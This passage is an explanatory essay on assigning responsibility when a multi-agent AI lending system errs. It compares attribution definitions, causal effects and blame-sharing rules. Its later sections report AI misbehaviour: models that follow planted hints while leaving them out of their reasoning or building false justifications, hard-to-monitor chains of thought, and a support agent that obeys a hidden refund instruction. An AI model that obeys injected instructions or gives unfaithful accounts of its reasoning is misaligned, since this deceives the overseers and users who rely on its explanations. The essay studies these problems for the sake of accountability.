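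The bank could test which is closer to the truth. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in reviewers' queues and counting how many they catch, as well as tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. The results of the planted-error test are fairer evidence than the time spent on one bad decision. If most officers confirm the files with planted errors, replacing this officer will achieve very little, but if most catch the errors, the bank has grounds to ask what this officer did differently.

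### Finding causes without assigning blame

Aviation has long separated the search for causes from the search for someone to blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, on ICAO's magazine site Uniting Aviation, the only aim of an investigation is to help prevent future accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so in their own proceedings.

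This separation took decades to develop. The list of amendments in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) shows that the rules date from 1951, but ICAO added the separation from blame proceedings only in 1994. It added provisions on voluntary reporting of incidents without punishment in 2001, and a provision against disclosing the names of the people involved in 2010. The reason for these protections is that a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows, and has little reason to report it if the likely result is dismissal.

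Banks have near misses too. An officer might notice that summaries often lack dates, or might have confirmed dozens of them without looking. The bank needs to hear about this before an applicant complains, but it probably won't if it has just disciplined someone over a nine-second confirmation. This argument applies only to people, though. Blaming the summarising agent for one mistake won't make it conceal the next, so concern about reporting is no reason to avoid naming step 3.

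Aviation suggests that identifying the step that failed does matter, because investigators examine flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records to learn what failed and when. ICAO restricts what others may do with some of that evidence. A bank could similarly let its engineers see officers' timings but keep those timings out of performance reviews.

### What an organisation still needs to know

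Holding the bank responsible gets the applicant a remedy, but the bank then has to decide what to change. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading answer so that it could update the chatbot. For the fix to last, someone had to know where the answer came from. If the chatbot had taken it from an outdated document, correcting that one answer would leave the document there to cause other mistakes.

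Liability doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate what went wrong. An order to pay C$812 costs an airline less than a proper investigation, and most customers with a similar complaint will never file a claim. A bank could reasonably conclude that paying the few applicants who complain is cheaper than repairing the system. Regulators who want faulty systems repaired may therefore have to require an investigation as well as compensation.

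The officer may also need the failed step to be identified. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that, when a human and a machine both err, people's first instinct is to blame the human more. The officer's best defence would be a record of what the screen showed, because it would prove that the date had disappeared before the file arrived. The same record could count against an officer who had a clearly dated file and plenty of time. If the bank accepts responsibility only for the system as a whole, it may compensate the applicant and still quietly dismiss the officer, who would have no evidence to contest the dismissal.

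Suppliers complicate this further. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a legal writer not involved in the AI teams study, notes that one company's agent often delegates tasks to agents built by others, while emerging liability rules assume a single agent. Suppose the bank bought its retrieval tool from one firm and its summariser from another. The bank can compensate the applicant without knowing which one failed, but it can't recover the money without showing which firm broke its contract. The retrieval firm could say, perhaps rightly, that the checking agent would have caught the old file if the summary had kept its date. The summariser firm could say, perhaps also rightly, that there would have been nothing to catch if the file had been current.

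## Which step counts as the responsible one

Suppose the retrieval firm and the summariser firm take their dispute to an arbitrator, and the bank hands over a complete log that both firms accept. The arbitrator knows what happened at every step but still can't name the responsible step, because researchers define "responsible step" in several ways, and different steps of the same run fit different definitions.

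### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues take a failed run and correct one mistake in it, keeping the earlier steps unchanged and having the later steps follow on correctly. If the corrected run succeeds, they call the mistake a decisive error. In symbols, the mistake at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, where τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with that mistake corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If a run contains several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the principal cause.

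The loan run contains four steps where a different action could have changed the outcome. A current file at step 2 would have produced a score of 30. A date in the summary at step 3 would have shown a competent checking agent that the file was too old. The checking agent could have rejected the undated summary at step 5, and the officer could have queried the refusal at step 6. Step 2 came first, so this definition makes it the responsible step and places responsibility on the retrieval firm.

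The retrieval firm might object that the definition assumes everyone downstream would have acted correctly, when the real checking agent might have missed the date even if the summary had included it. *ReCast* (2026) avoids this assumption by letting the system itself continue from the corrected step. But it considers only models' actions as candidates, so it could never identify the credit officer's action as the responsible step.

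Choosing the earliest error is also just a convention. When several errors qualify, *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each one explains the failure. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* selects the comparison at step 16 as the responsible step. *SIRCA* (2026) returns a set of root causes and reduces it to one step only for tests that demand a single answer. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three replacements for each step and holds a step responsible if any of them turns failure into success, so several steps of one run can qualify.

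All of these methods need a standard for what counts as a mistake. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) looks for the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done. An ideal planner might have told the retrieval tool to fetch a fresh file. The responsible step would then be step 1, which nobody has suspected so far.

People find even the basic definition hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, later had the language model Claude find where the fault first entered in 88 of those runs. In 37 of them, Claude chose an earlier step than the experts had. Wang and colleagues say the two labels "answer different questions", since Claude's marks where the run first went astray and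 the experts' marks which correction would have saved it. That may be right, but the experts' rule was to choose the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. So where Claude chose an earlier step, either correcting it wouldn't have been enough or the experts didn't follow their rule.

### The last missed duty to correct

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places responsibility much later, at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later step is explicitly meant to catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, the verifier's step is the responsible one.

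In the loan run, this points to step 5, because checking dates was part of the checking agent's task. If the officer also had a duty to check the file, the bank could have avoided the mistake as late as step 6, and the officer's step would be the responsible one. The answer therefore depends on the officer's job description, which the bank wrote. If the bank added a second officer to sign off refusals, responsibility would move again, although the old file and the missing date would be unchanged.

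Chen and colleagues also give a formal version, which doesn't mention duties. The failure step is the smallest t for which every valid continuation of the run after step t ends in failure. Read literally, this is very hard to satisfy, because language models choose their words partly at random and a later agent nearly always has some chance of noticing the problem. An officer with no duty to check dates might still have asked about this one. Under the formal version, failure became inevitable only when the officer confirmed the refusal, so the failure step is step 6, even where the version based on duties gives step 5.

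Chen and colleagues collected runs from only three systems, but experts applied the definition to those runs fairly consistently. Agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The point of commitment

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tries to find the step at which a run's outcome was settled. The method keeps the run unchanged up to some step, has the same model make that step's choice again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares how often the run fails. The point of commitment is the last step at which choosing again detectably changes the failure rate.

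Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it follows mechanically from the decision. If the agent chose again at the tool call, it would still issue the refund, so the point of commitment is the decision.

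To see why Shah takes the last such step and not the one with the largest effect, suppose the bank's system behaves as follows when it handles this application again:

- The retrieval tool always returns the old copy, and the scoring model always returns 70.
- The summariser keeps the date half the time.
- The checking agent rejects 90% of summaries with an old date and 20% of those with no date. The bank then fetches a current file and grants the loan.
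- The officer confirms everything.

| Run again from | Refusals | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, 2 or 3 | 45% | −55 points |
| Step 4 or 5 | 80% | −20 points |
| Step 6 or 7 | 100% | 0 |

The planning and the retrieval matter less than the summary, and the scoring less than the check, even though rerunning the earlier steps appears to have as much effect. The plan and the retrieved file stay the same when the bank reruns those steps. Refusals fall because the summariser and the checking agent, which come later, also run again. The bank therefore can't identify the cause from the size of the change. Under Shah's rule, the responsible step is the last one with any effect, which is step 5.

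However, the rule's result depends on how many repetitions are run. Suppose the officer would overrule one refusal in 20 on a second look. Twenty repetitions would probably not distinguish that rate from zero, so the rule would still select step 5. A thousand repetitions would, and the rule would then select the officer's step because of a much smaller effect. In practice, nobody can show the same officer the same file a thousand times as if it were new.

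### A chain whose causes are known

The last table combines what a step did with what later steps did on another attempt. Mahale separates these using three effects. A step's total effect is the change in the outcome when that step changes. Its direct effect is the change that remains when every later step stays as it was in the actual run. Its mediated effect is the rest, which comes from later steps changing in response.

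The old credit file affected the refusal only indirectly, through the summary, the score, the check and the confirmation. If those had stayed the same, the bank would have refused the loan even after retrieving a current file. Anyone who counted only direct effects would blame the final tool call.

Mahale tests these ideas on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An idle step produces a₀ by tossing a fair coin. Nothing later uses it.
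2. A retrieval produces a₁ by tossing a fair coin.
3. A second idle step produces a₂ in the same way.
4. A tool call draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.9, it copies the retrieval, so a₃ = a₁. Otherwise it does the opposite, so a₃ = 1 − a₁.

The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, so half comes directly from the retrieval and half through the tool call. In the run Mahale analyses, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u is 0.77, so y is 1.

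In Shah's method, every step after the one being redrawn also draws new random numbers. When the retrieval tosses its coin again, a₁ averages 0.5. The tool call copies or reverses a₁, so a₃ and the outcome also average 0.5, and the retrieval's total effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. When the first idle step tosses its coin again, the result doesn't affect the outcome, but the retrieval comes later and tosses again too, so the outcome still averages 0.5. The method therefore gives a step that does nothing the same total effect as the step that matters most. Mahale proved that this happens on every run of the chain.

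With the later randomness held fixed, repeating the first idle step's toss leaves the retrieval's toss unchanged, so the outcome stays at 1 and the effect is 0. Repeating the retrieval's toss leaves u at 0.77, so the tool call copies the new result. The outcome is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the effect is −0.50.

We find the direct effect of the retrieval by fixing the tool call at a₃ = 1 as well. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The mediated effect is −0.50 − (−0.25) = −0.25.

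| Step | Total effect, new randomness | Total effect, fixed randomness | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Fixing the randomness fails to solve the problem in about one run in ten. If u is 0.9 or more, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of a₁ and a₃ is 1 and the other is 0, so y is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produces, and the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero. Its direct effect still has a size of 0.25, but the two paths cancel out, so more repetitions wouldn't help. Exact cancellation requires the paths to have equal weight, and it disappeared when Mahale tried other weights. Under this method, an idle step always scores zero, but so can a step that affects the outcome.

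Percentages become misleading when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs and only partly cancel. Mahale changes the outcome to y = 0.2a₁ − 0.8a₃ and finds a total effect of +0.30, with −0.10 direct and +0.40 mediated, so the mediated effect is 133% of the total. Something similar could happen in a lending system if a retrieved document supported approval but also caused a later check to raise a flag.

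A step can also score zero because its output never varies. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, rerunning it would never change anything. In the loan case, the retrieval tool always returns the old copy, so methods that rerun steps attribute no effect of its own to the tool. Zhang and colleagues' definition instead substitutes a correct file, which makes the tool the responsible step.

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain and compared the results with the step that had the largest fixed-randomness effect. Shah's rule selected the tool call in every run, but the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible. The tool call was the last point at which the outcome could still change, so it is the more useful answer for someone deciding where to put an emergency stop. Someone deciding which component to improve would probably want the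 retrieval, because its own action made most of the difference.

This is a constructed model with four steps and known equations. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring data identify the steps that matter in a live system, but had no such system and didn't run it. The 52 disagreements show that two reasonable rules can conflict even in a very simple case, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in banks.

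### Why the log can't supply the answer

Each of these effects compares what happened with something that didn't happen, but a log records only what happened. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, point out that several causal models can fit the same observations perfectly yet imply different outcomes for what would have happened otherwise. To get a single answer, the researchers have to assume something about how chance enters the system. Without such an assumption or the ability to test the system, even a log of a million runs wouldn't be enough for the bank to determine these effects.

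Given their assumptions, they can also estimate how much of a mediated effect passes through each route. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the assistant's advice to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of working. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

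The same division could be informative at the bank. Better training for officers might help if most of the effect of a missing date comes through the officer's behaviour, but it won't help if most of it comes through software that nobody can interrupt.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far mostly pick out one step. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) instead gives every cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone.

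If a candidate wins an election 11–0, one voter's switch would change the winner only if five others also switched. Each voter's switch is one of the six needed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so each of them has a degree of 1.

In the loan run, the refusal depended on each of its five causes, from the old file to the final tool call, so each has a degree of 1. The measure is more informative when causes are redundant. Suppose the bank had bought files from two credit bureaus, both files still listed the deleted default, and a default in either was enough for a refusal. Correcting one file wouldn't have prevented the refusal unless someone also corrected the other, so each retrieval would have a degree of 1/2. That describes the causal structure accurately, but it would be a strange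 basis for compensation, because a careless supplier would owe less if a second supplier had been careless too.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

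The officer's blame depends on how often they had reason to believe that summaries rest on outdated files. The blame for confirming this refusal is 1/50 if the officer reasonably believed that one summary in 50 did, but 1/5 if the bank had warned officers that it was one in five. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a high number doesn't show that the person was morally at fault.

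The degree of responsibility also depends on the model of the case. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's throw would have broken the bottle anyway. If it also includes whose rock hit, her degree is 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no "right" model, and thinks people should argue openly about which one describes the world better. For instance, a model that omits smoking cannot identify it as the cause of someone's lung cancer.

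Research on agents contains an example of such an omission. The runs collected by Zhang and colleagues include 58 by a single hand-built system. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts who assigned blame could only choose among the agents, and in most of those 26 runs they blamed one that the filter hadn't stopped.

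### Dividing the blame

A bank that wants its suppliers to share the cost of an error needs shares that add up to the total. Shapley values add up this way, unlike degrees of responsibility, and can be calculated for steps in a decision as well as for facts about an applicant.

Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. When either step is rerun, it goes wrong 30% of the time. If both are rerun, the run fails 9% of the time, so together they account for 91 percentage points of the failure. Rerunning only one leaves a 30% failure rate, so each step seems to account for 70 points on its own, for a total of 140. The Shapley calculation gave the two steps 44 and 45 points and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero.

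Given the loan system's invented behaviour, the bank refuses 45% of the time when the summariser and the checking agent are both rerun, which leaves 55 percentage points to divide between them. Restoring the actual undated summary raises refusals to 80%, and then restoring the check's actual pass raises them to 100%. In this order, the summary contributes 35 points and the check 20. If the pass is restored first, refusals rise to 100% at once, so the check contributes 55 points and the summary none. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points to the summary and 37.5 to the check. This method favours the retrieval firm, because its tool makes the same mistake every time and so gets no share.

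Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, asked which fairness conditions a rule for dividing blame can meet at once. They study agents that work together and fall short of the best possible result. Four of their conditions are:

- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole loss.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
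- Invariance: an agent that contributes nothing gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for behaving in a way that leads to an equal or better result, given how the others behave.

They proved that no rule can satisfy all four. Shapley values meet the first three and fail the last, which is easiest to see with an example. Suppose the bank's monthly losses from wrongful refusals and delays, in thousands of pounds, are as follows:

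| | With the actual, unreliable checking agent | With an ideal checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer works quickly | 10 | 0 |
| Officer double-checks every file | 6 | 5 |

Double-checking is sensible with the actual agent but would only cause delay with an ideal one. The officer's share is the average of how much improving the officer saves before the agent is improved and how much it saves afterward.

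If an officer who works quickly improves first, by switching to double-checking, losses fall by 4. If the agent improves first, losses are already zero when the officer improves, so the officer's change reduces them by 0. The officer's share is the average of the two reductions, which is 2.

Now suppose the officer double-checks. Improving the officer first saves nothing, because double-checking is already the best response to an unreliable agent. If the agent improves first, losses are 5, and the officer can eliminate them by no longer double-checking. The officer's share is the average of these two savings, 2.5.

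So the officer who reduces the bank's losses from 10 to 6 gets more blame than the one who doesn't. A bank that used Shapley shares in performance reviews would discourage its staff from making up for bad software.

A simpler rule assigns each agent blame for the loss it could have prevented by changing its own behaviour alone. This satisfies the last three conditions, but the totals can be absurd. In one of Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's tests with four agents, any one agent could have put things right, and the rule assigned them more blame in total than the whole loss. When it took two agents to put things right, the rule assigned no blame. The researchers propose a compromise that never assigns more than the total loss and meets a weaker version of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

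Which condition to drop depends on what the shares are for. If suppliers have to reimburse the bank for compensation paid to an applicant, the shares should add up to the whole amount, and Shapley values are reasonable. If the aim is to encourage better work, it's more important not to penalise improvement, and the bank can cover any amount the rule leaves unassigned.

They also consider what to do when nobody knows exactly how an agent behaves. One of their conditions is that missing information must never increase an agent's blame. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their experiments, calculating Shapley values from a best guess usually blamed someone too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version, which gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the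 evidence, avoided this but assigned less blame overall. This caution seems right for an officer whose screen the bank failed to record, but wrong for the bank itself, which chose what to record. The tribunal in the Air Canada case counted the airline's missing evidence against it.

### Causes before the run

The summariser firm could argue that the loss of the date began long before the loan application, when another company trained the language model. Perhaps one stage of that training rewarded short summaries. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a training stage's responsibility by asking how the model would behave if the updates made in that stage had never happened. For an input x, the effect of stage S is

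γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ stands for the finished model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and γ measures how well the model does on x.

Training a large model again without one stage would be very expensive, so the method estimates the stage's effect from a record of the original training. In a simple test, the researchers removed every 4 from a set of images of handwritten digits, then inserted a single 4 at one point in training. The method correctly estimated that this update had a large positive effect on the model's ability to recognise 4s.

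They also checked their estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. The correlation between the estimates and the retrained results ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across stages for a classifier of toxic comments, and from 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of celebrities' photographs, where it was lowest for the first stage. Early stages are generally harder to estimate because later updates can amplify a small change, and the possible error rises exponentially with the number of updates that follow. It is not yet known whether the method can work on the largest models.

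Even a perfect estimate would measure something different from what the earlier definitions describe. It might show that a stage made the model more likely to drop dates, but not why the model dropped this date when it might have kept it on another attempt. The estimate also helps little with initial training, the earliest and largest stage. Without that stage, a language model couldn't write a summary at all, so it is "responsible" for everything the model does. The method is most useful for comparing later stages that somebody could realistically have left out or changed.

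Blaming the training doesn't excuse the bank or the summariser firm, because either could have tested whether the model kept dates in its summaries. But if the same model serves a hundred lenders, changing its training might protect far more applicants than adding a check at one bank.

### Declaring the question in advance

More evidence won't settle which definition is correct, since each answers a question that somebody has a good reason to ask.

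| Who asks | Question | Answer for the loan run |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer preventing a repeat | Which was the first error whose correction would have saved the run? | Step 2 |
| Manager of the review process | Who last failed in a duty to catch the error? | Step 5, or step 6 if the officer had to check the file |
| Designer of an emergency stop | When could another attempt last have changed the outcome? | Step 5, if the officer confirms everything |
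| Accountant dividing the cost | How much did each step add to the risk of refusal? | 17.5 points for step 3 and 37.5 for step 5 |
| Developer of the language model | Which part of training made the model drop dates? | Unknown without the training records |

Mahale concludes that anyone who presents an attribution has to say which question it answers. It would be better still to specify the question before the dispute, because once the firms know what each definition implies, the summariser firm will argue for the earliest error and the retrieval firm for the last missed duty. A bank that wants to protect both suppliers will argue that the officer had a duty to check the file.

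The bank could write the choice into its contracts and procedures. It would need to specify which steps and people are candidates, whether an investigator replaces a faulty action with a correct one or lets the system choose again, what happens to the later steps, and how to choose if several steps qualify. Some of these decisions also affect what the bank must log. To hold later randomness fixed, for example, it must record how each random choice arose, which Mahale says takes no extra work if engineers build it in from the start but is impossible to add afterwards.

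A rule for choosing the responsible step can be unfair even if a bank declares it openly and follows it faithfully. A bank that always looks for the last missed duty will keep finding fault with its reviewing officers and never with the source of its data. The officers therefore have as much reason as the data suppliers to want a say in which rule the bank adopts.

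## Whether explanations given afterwards show what caused a decision

Whichever rule the bank adopts, its suppliers will look for evidence that clears them. Suppose the summariser firm shows the arbitrator two explanations. The first, a Shapley breakdown, attributes most of the score to the applicant's short credit history, which makes the missing date look unimportant. The second is the checking agent's written reply, when asked why it had passed the file, that the file was complete and up to date. The weight these explanations deserve depends on how well others like them perform in tests where researchers know, or can find out, what produced the decision.

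### Explanations of scoring models

LIME and Shapley values gave different explanations of the refused loan, depending on the weighting or the comparison group. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four real datasets, and compared which facts each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each fact counted for or against. The methods often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they asked said they handle such disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

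Each method measures something slightly different, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But the disagreement lets a bank pick a convenient reason by choosing the method, just as it could by choosing the comparison group.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more troubling result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. A simple case shows the idea. Imagine a lender whose model uses only income. The applicant earns £30,000, the person chosen for comparison earns £50,000, and the model could be either of these:

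| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (applicant) | 70 | 70 |
| £35,000 | 55 | 80 |
| £50,000 (comparison) | 20 | 20 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning another £5,000 would help. It would help under model A but hurt under model B. Shapley values attribute 50 points to income under both models, because the attributions must add up to the gap between 70 and 20 and income is the only input. Someone who has only the explanation therefore can't tell whether earning more would help.

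The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any method with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score, and when two models are added together, their explanations must add together too. SHAP has both properties. LIME does not always have the first, since with narrow weighting its shares added up to 70 points for a gap of 50. The theorem also requires that the model could have almost any shape near the applicant, a condition neural networks easily meet. If the lender allowed only models in which the score falls steadily as income rises, model B would be impossible and the explanation would answer the applicant's question, which is a further argument for Rudin's restricted models.

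Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these methods can do no better than guessing on some questions. They did not prove that the methods usually fail on real loans, and many real scoring models probably look more like A than B. The affected questions include what a small change would do. A better way to answer that is to make the change and run the model again, as a counterfactual explanation does.

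The source of an explanation matters too, because researchers have shown that someone who controls a biased model can make its explanations look innocent.

### Planted hints

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a language model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question many times and record how often it picks each option. Then they add a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a line in the surrounding text that gives the answer as C, and ask again. Suppose the model picks C in 5% of attempts without the hint and 45% with it. Since only the hint changed, at least 40 of every 45 answers of C depended on it. If an explanation for one of these answers doesn't mention the hint, it has very probably left out the cause.

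Most of these tests examine a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This should be better evidence than reasons requested afterwards, because text can influence an answer only if it is written first.

Turpin and colleagues carried out the original test in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25% of the time,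 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step of the reasoning should change the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning and not on something unstated, the reasoning should include every critical cause, and it should be sound. The last condition is doubtful, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately. An investigator would want an accurate description even when the reasoning was bad.

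They also distinguish failures that mislead the reader from failures that only leave something out:

| Failure | Example | What a reader can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning defends an answer that something else determined | Told that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4, a model invents arithmetic that ends in 4 | Nothing about the cause, because the account is misleading |
| The reasoning contains an error that the answer doesn't share | A model works out a triangle's long side as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct 13 | The answer, but not the route to it |
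| The reasoning omits a shortcut | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly from memorised rough sums, but describes only carrying digits | The description, if other tests support it |

Critics say hint tests classify explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by asking three small models the same question many times and counting how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. For one type of hint, at least one of sixteen explanations from gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. The study concludes that much apparent unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

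That conclusion fairly describes what the models can produce, but it is less reassuring to an investigator. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in sixteen, but the loan run has one explanation for each step. Asking the checking agent sixteen more times might turn up a cause worth testing, but it wouldn't make the first explanation any more complete.

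Each hint test also covers only one shortcut that somebody thought of in advance. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more general measure, which compares how strongly the answer depends on the words of the prompt and on the words of the reasoning. If the prompt affects the answer mostly directly, rather than through the reasoning, then the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. The measure could alert an investigator that something is missing from an explanation, but it would not identify what is missing.

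### What recent models leave out

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) is the broadest recent test. It gave hints on difficult science questions to eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model was tested on 60 questions it could already answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, because using a hint is reasonable when a model can't answer without one.

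All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint, compared with 3 points for both gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B. How often a model followed hints also poorly predicted whether it mentioned them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but ranked in the middle for omitting them, while GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but followed them only moderately often.

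An investigator also has to know whether a text is the model's reasoning or its final answer, because the answer can omit influences that the reasoning mentions. In *Lie to Me* (2026), mentions of hints appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning but in none of its final answers, and in 97.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasoning but only 5.3% of its answers. A bank that stores only what an agent sends to the next step would therefore lose most of these mentions, and an applicant who sees only the letter would miss them too.

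The percentages depend on how the models' text is scored, because someone has to decide whether a passing reference to a hint counts as acknowledging it. In the same study, two scoring methods gave overall faithfulness of 69.7% and 82.6%, and they differed by 43 points for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Small differences between models in this research therefore mean little, but differences in scoring can't account for a gap as large as the one between 93% and zero.

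Training seems to affect what models leave out of their explanations. Dhoot and colleagues tested four published stages in the training of one model, OLMo-3. After the stage in which it learned from example responses, the model followed hints most often but also mentioned them most. It would often work out the right answer, note that the hint disagreed, and give the hinted answer anyway. The next stage trained it to produce responses that raters prefer. It then followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the result as its own. Dhoot and colleagues don't generalise beyond this one model family, but their results suggest that a more convincing explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

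In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, without planted hints, then searched for its cause by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, they asked Gemma-3-27B to describe a short function call, randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called the two inputs "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names had apparently misled the model into treating the inputs as the ends of a range. Using the same procedure on reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning, including some where that reasoning was unfaithful.

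### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Sometimes a model can't avoid showing its reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that models therefore struggle to hide reasoning about hard tasks, but they tested only Google's Gemini models.

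Dhoot and colleagues checked this with complex hints, which gave a calculation whose result pointed to an option instead of naming it. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following such a hint without mentioning it fell to about the level expected by chance. For GPT-5.5, the excess over chance dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always mentioned them. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with an excess of 17 points, although it was tested with a different type of complex hint from the others.

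These results support reading a model's reasoning when the task is hard, but the experiment can't show whether a model was unable to work out the hint silently or was less willing to use it after reasoning openly. Nobody told the models to hide anything, either. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured difficulty by comparing how accurately each model decoded hints with and without written reasoning. For multiplying large numbers, writing the reasoning down improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Encouragingly, models usually wrote out their use of a complex hint even when they could have decoded it silently. This seems to be a habit rather than a necessity, so later training could remove it.

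Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A bank that has tested how much of its reasoning its current model writes down would have to repeat the test after every upgrade.

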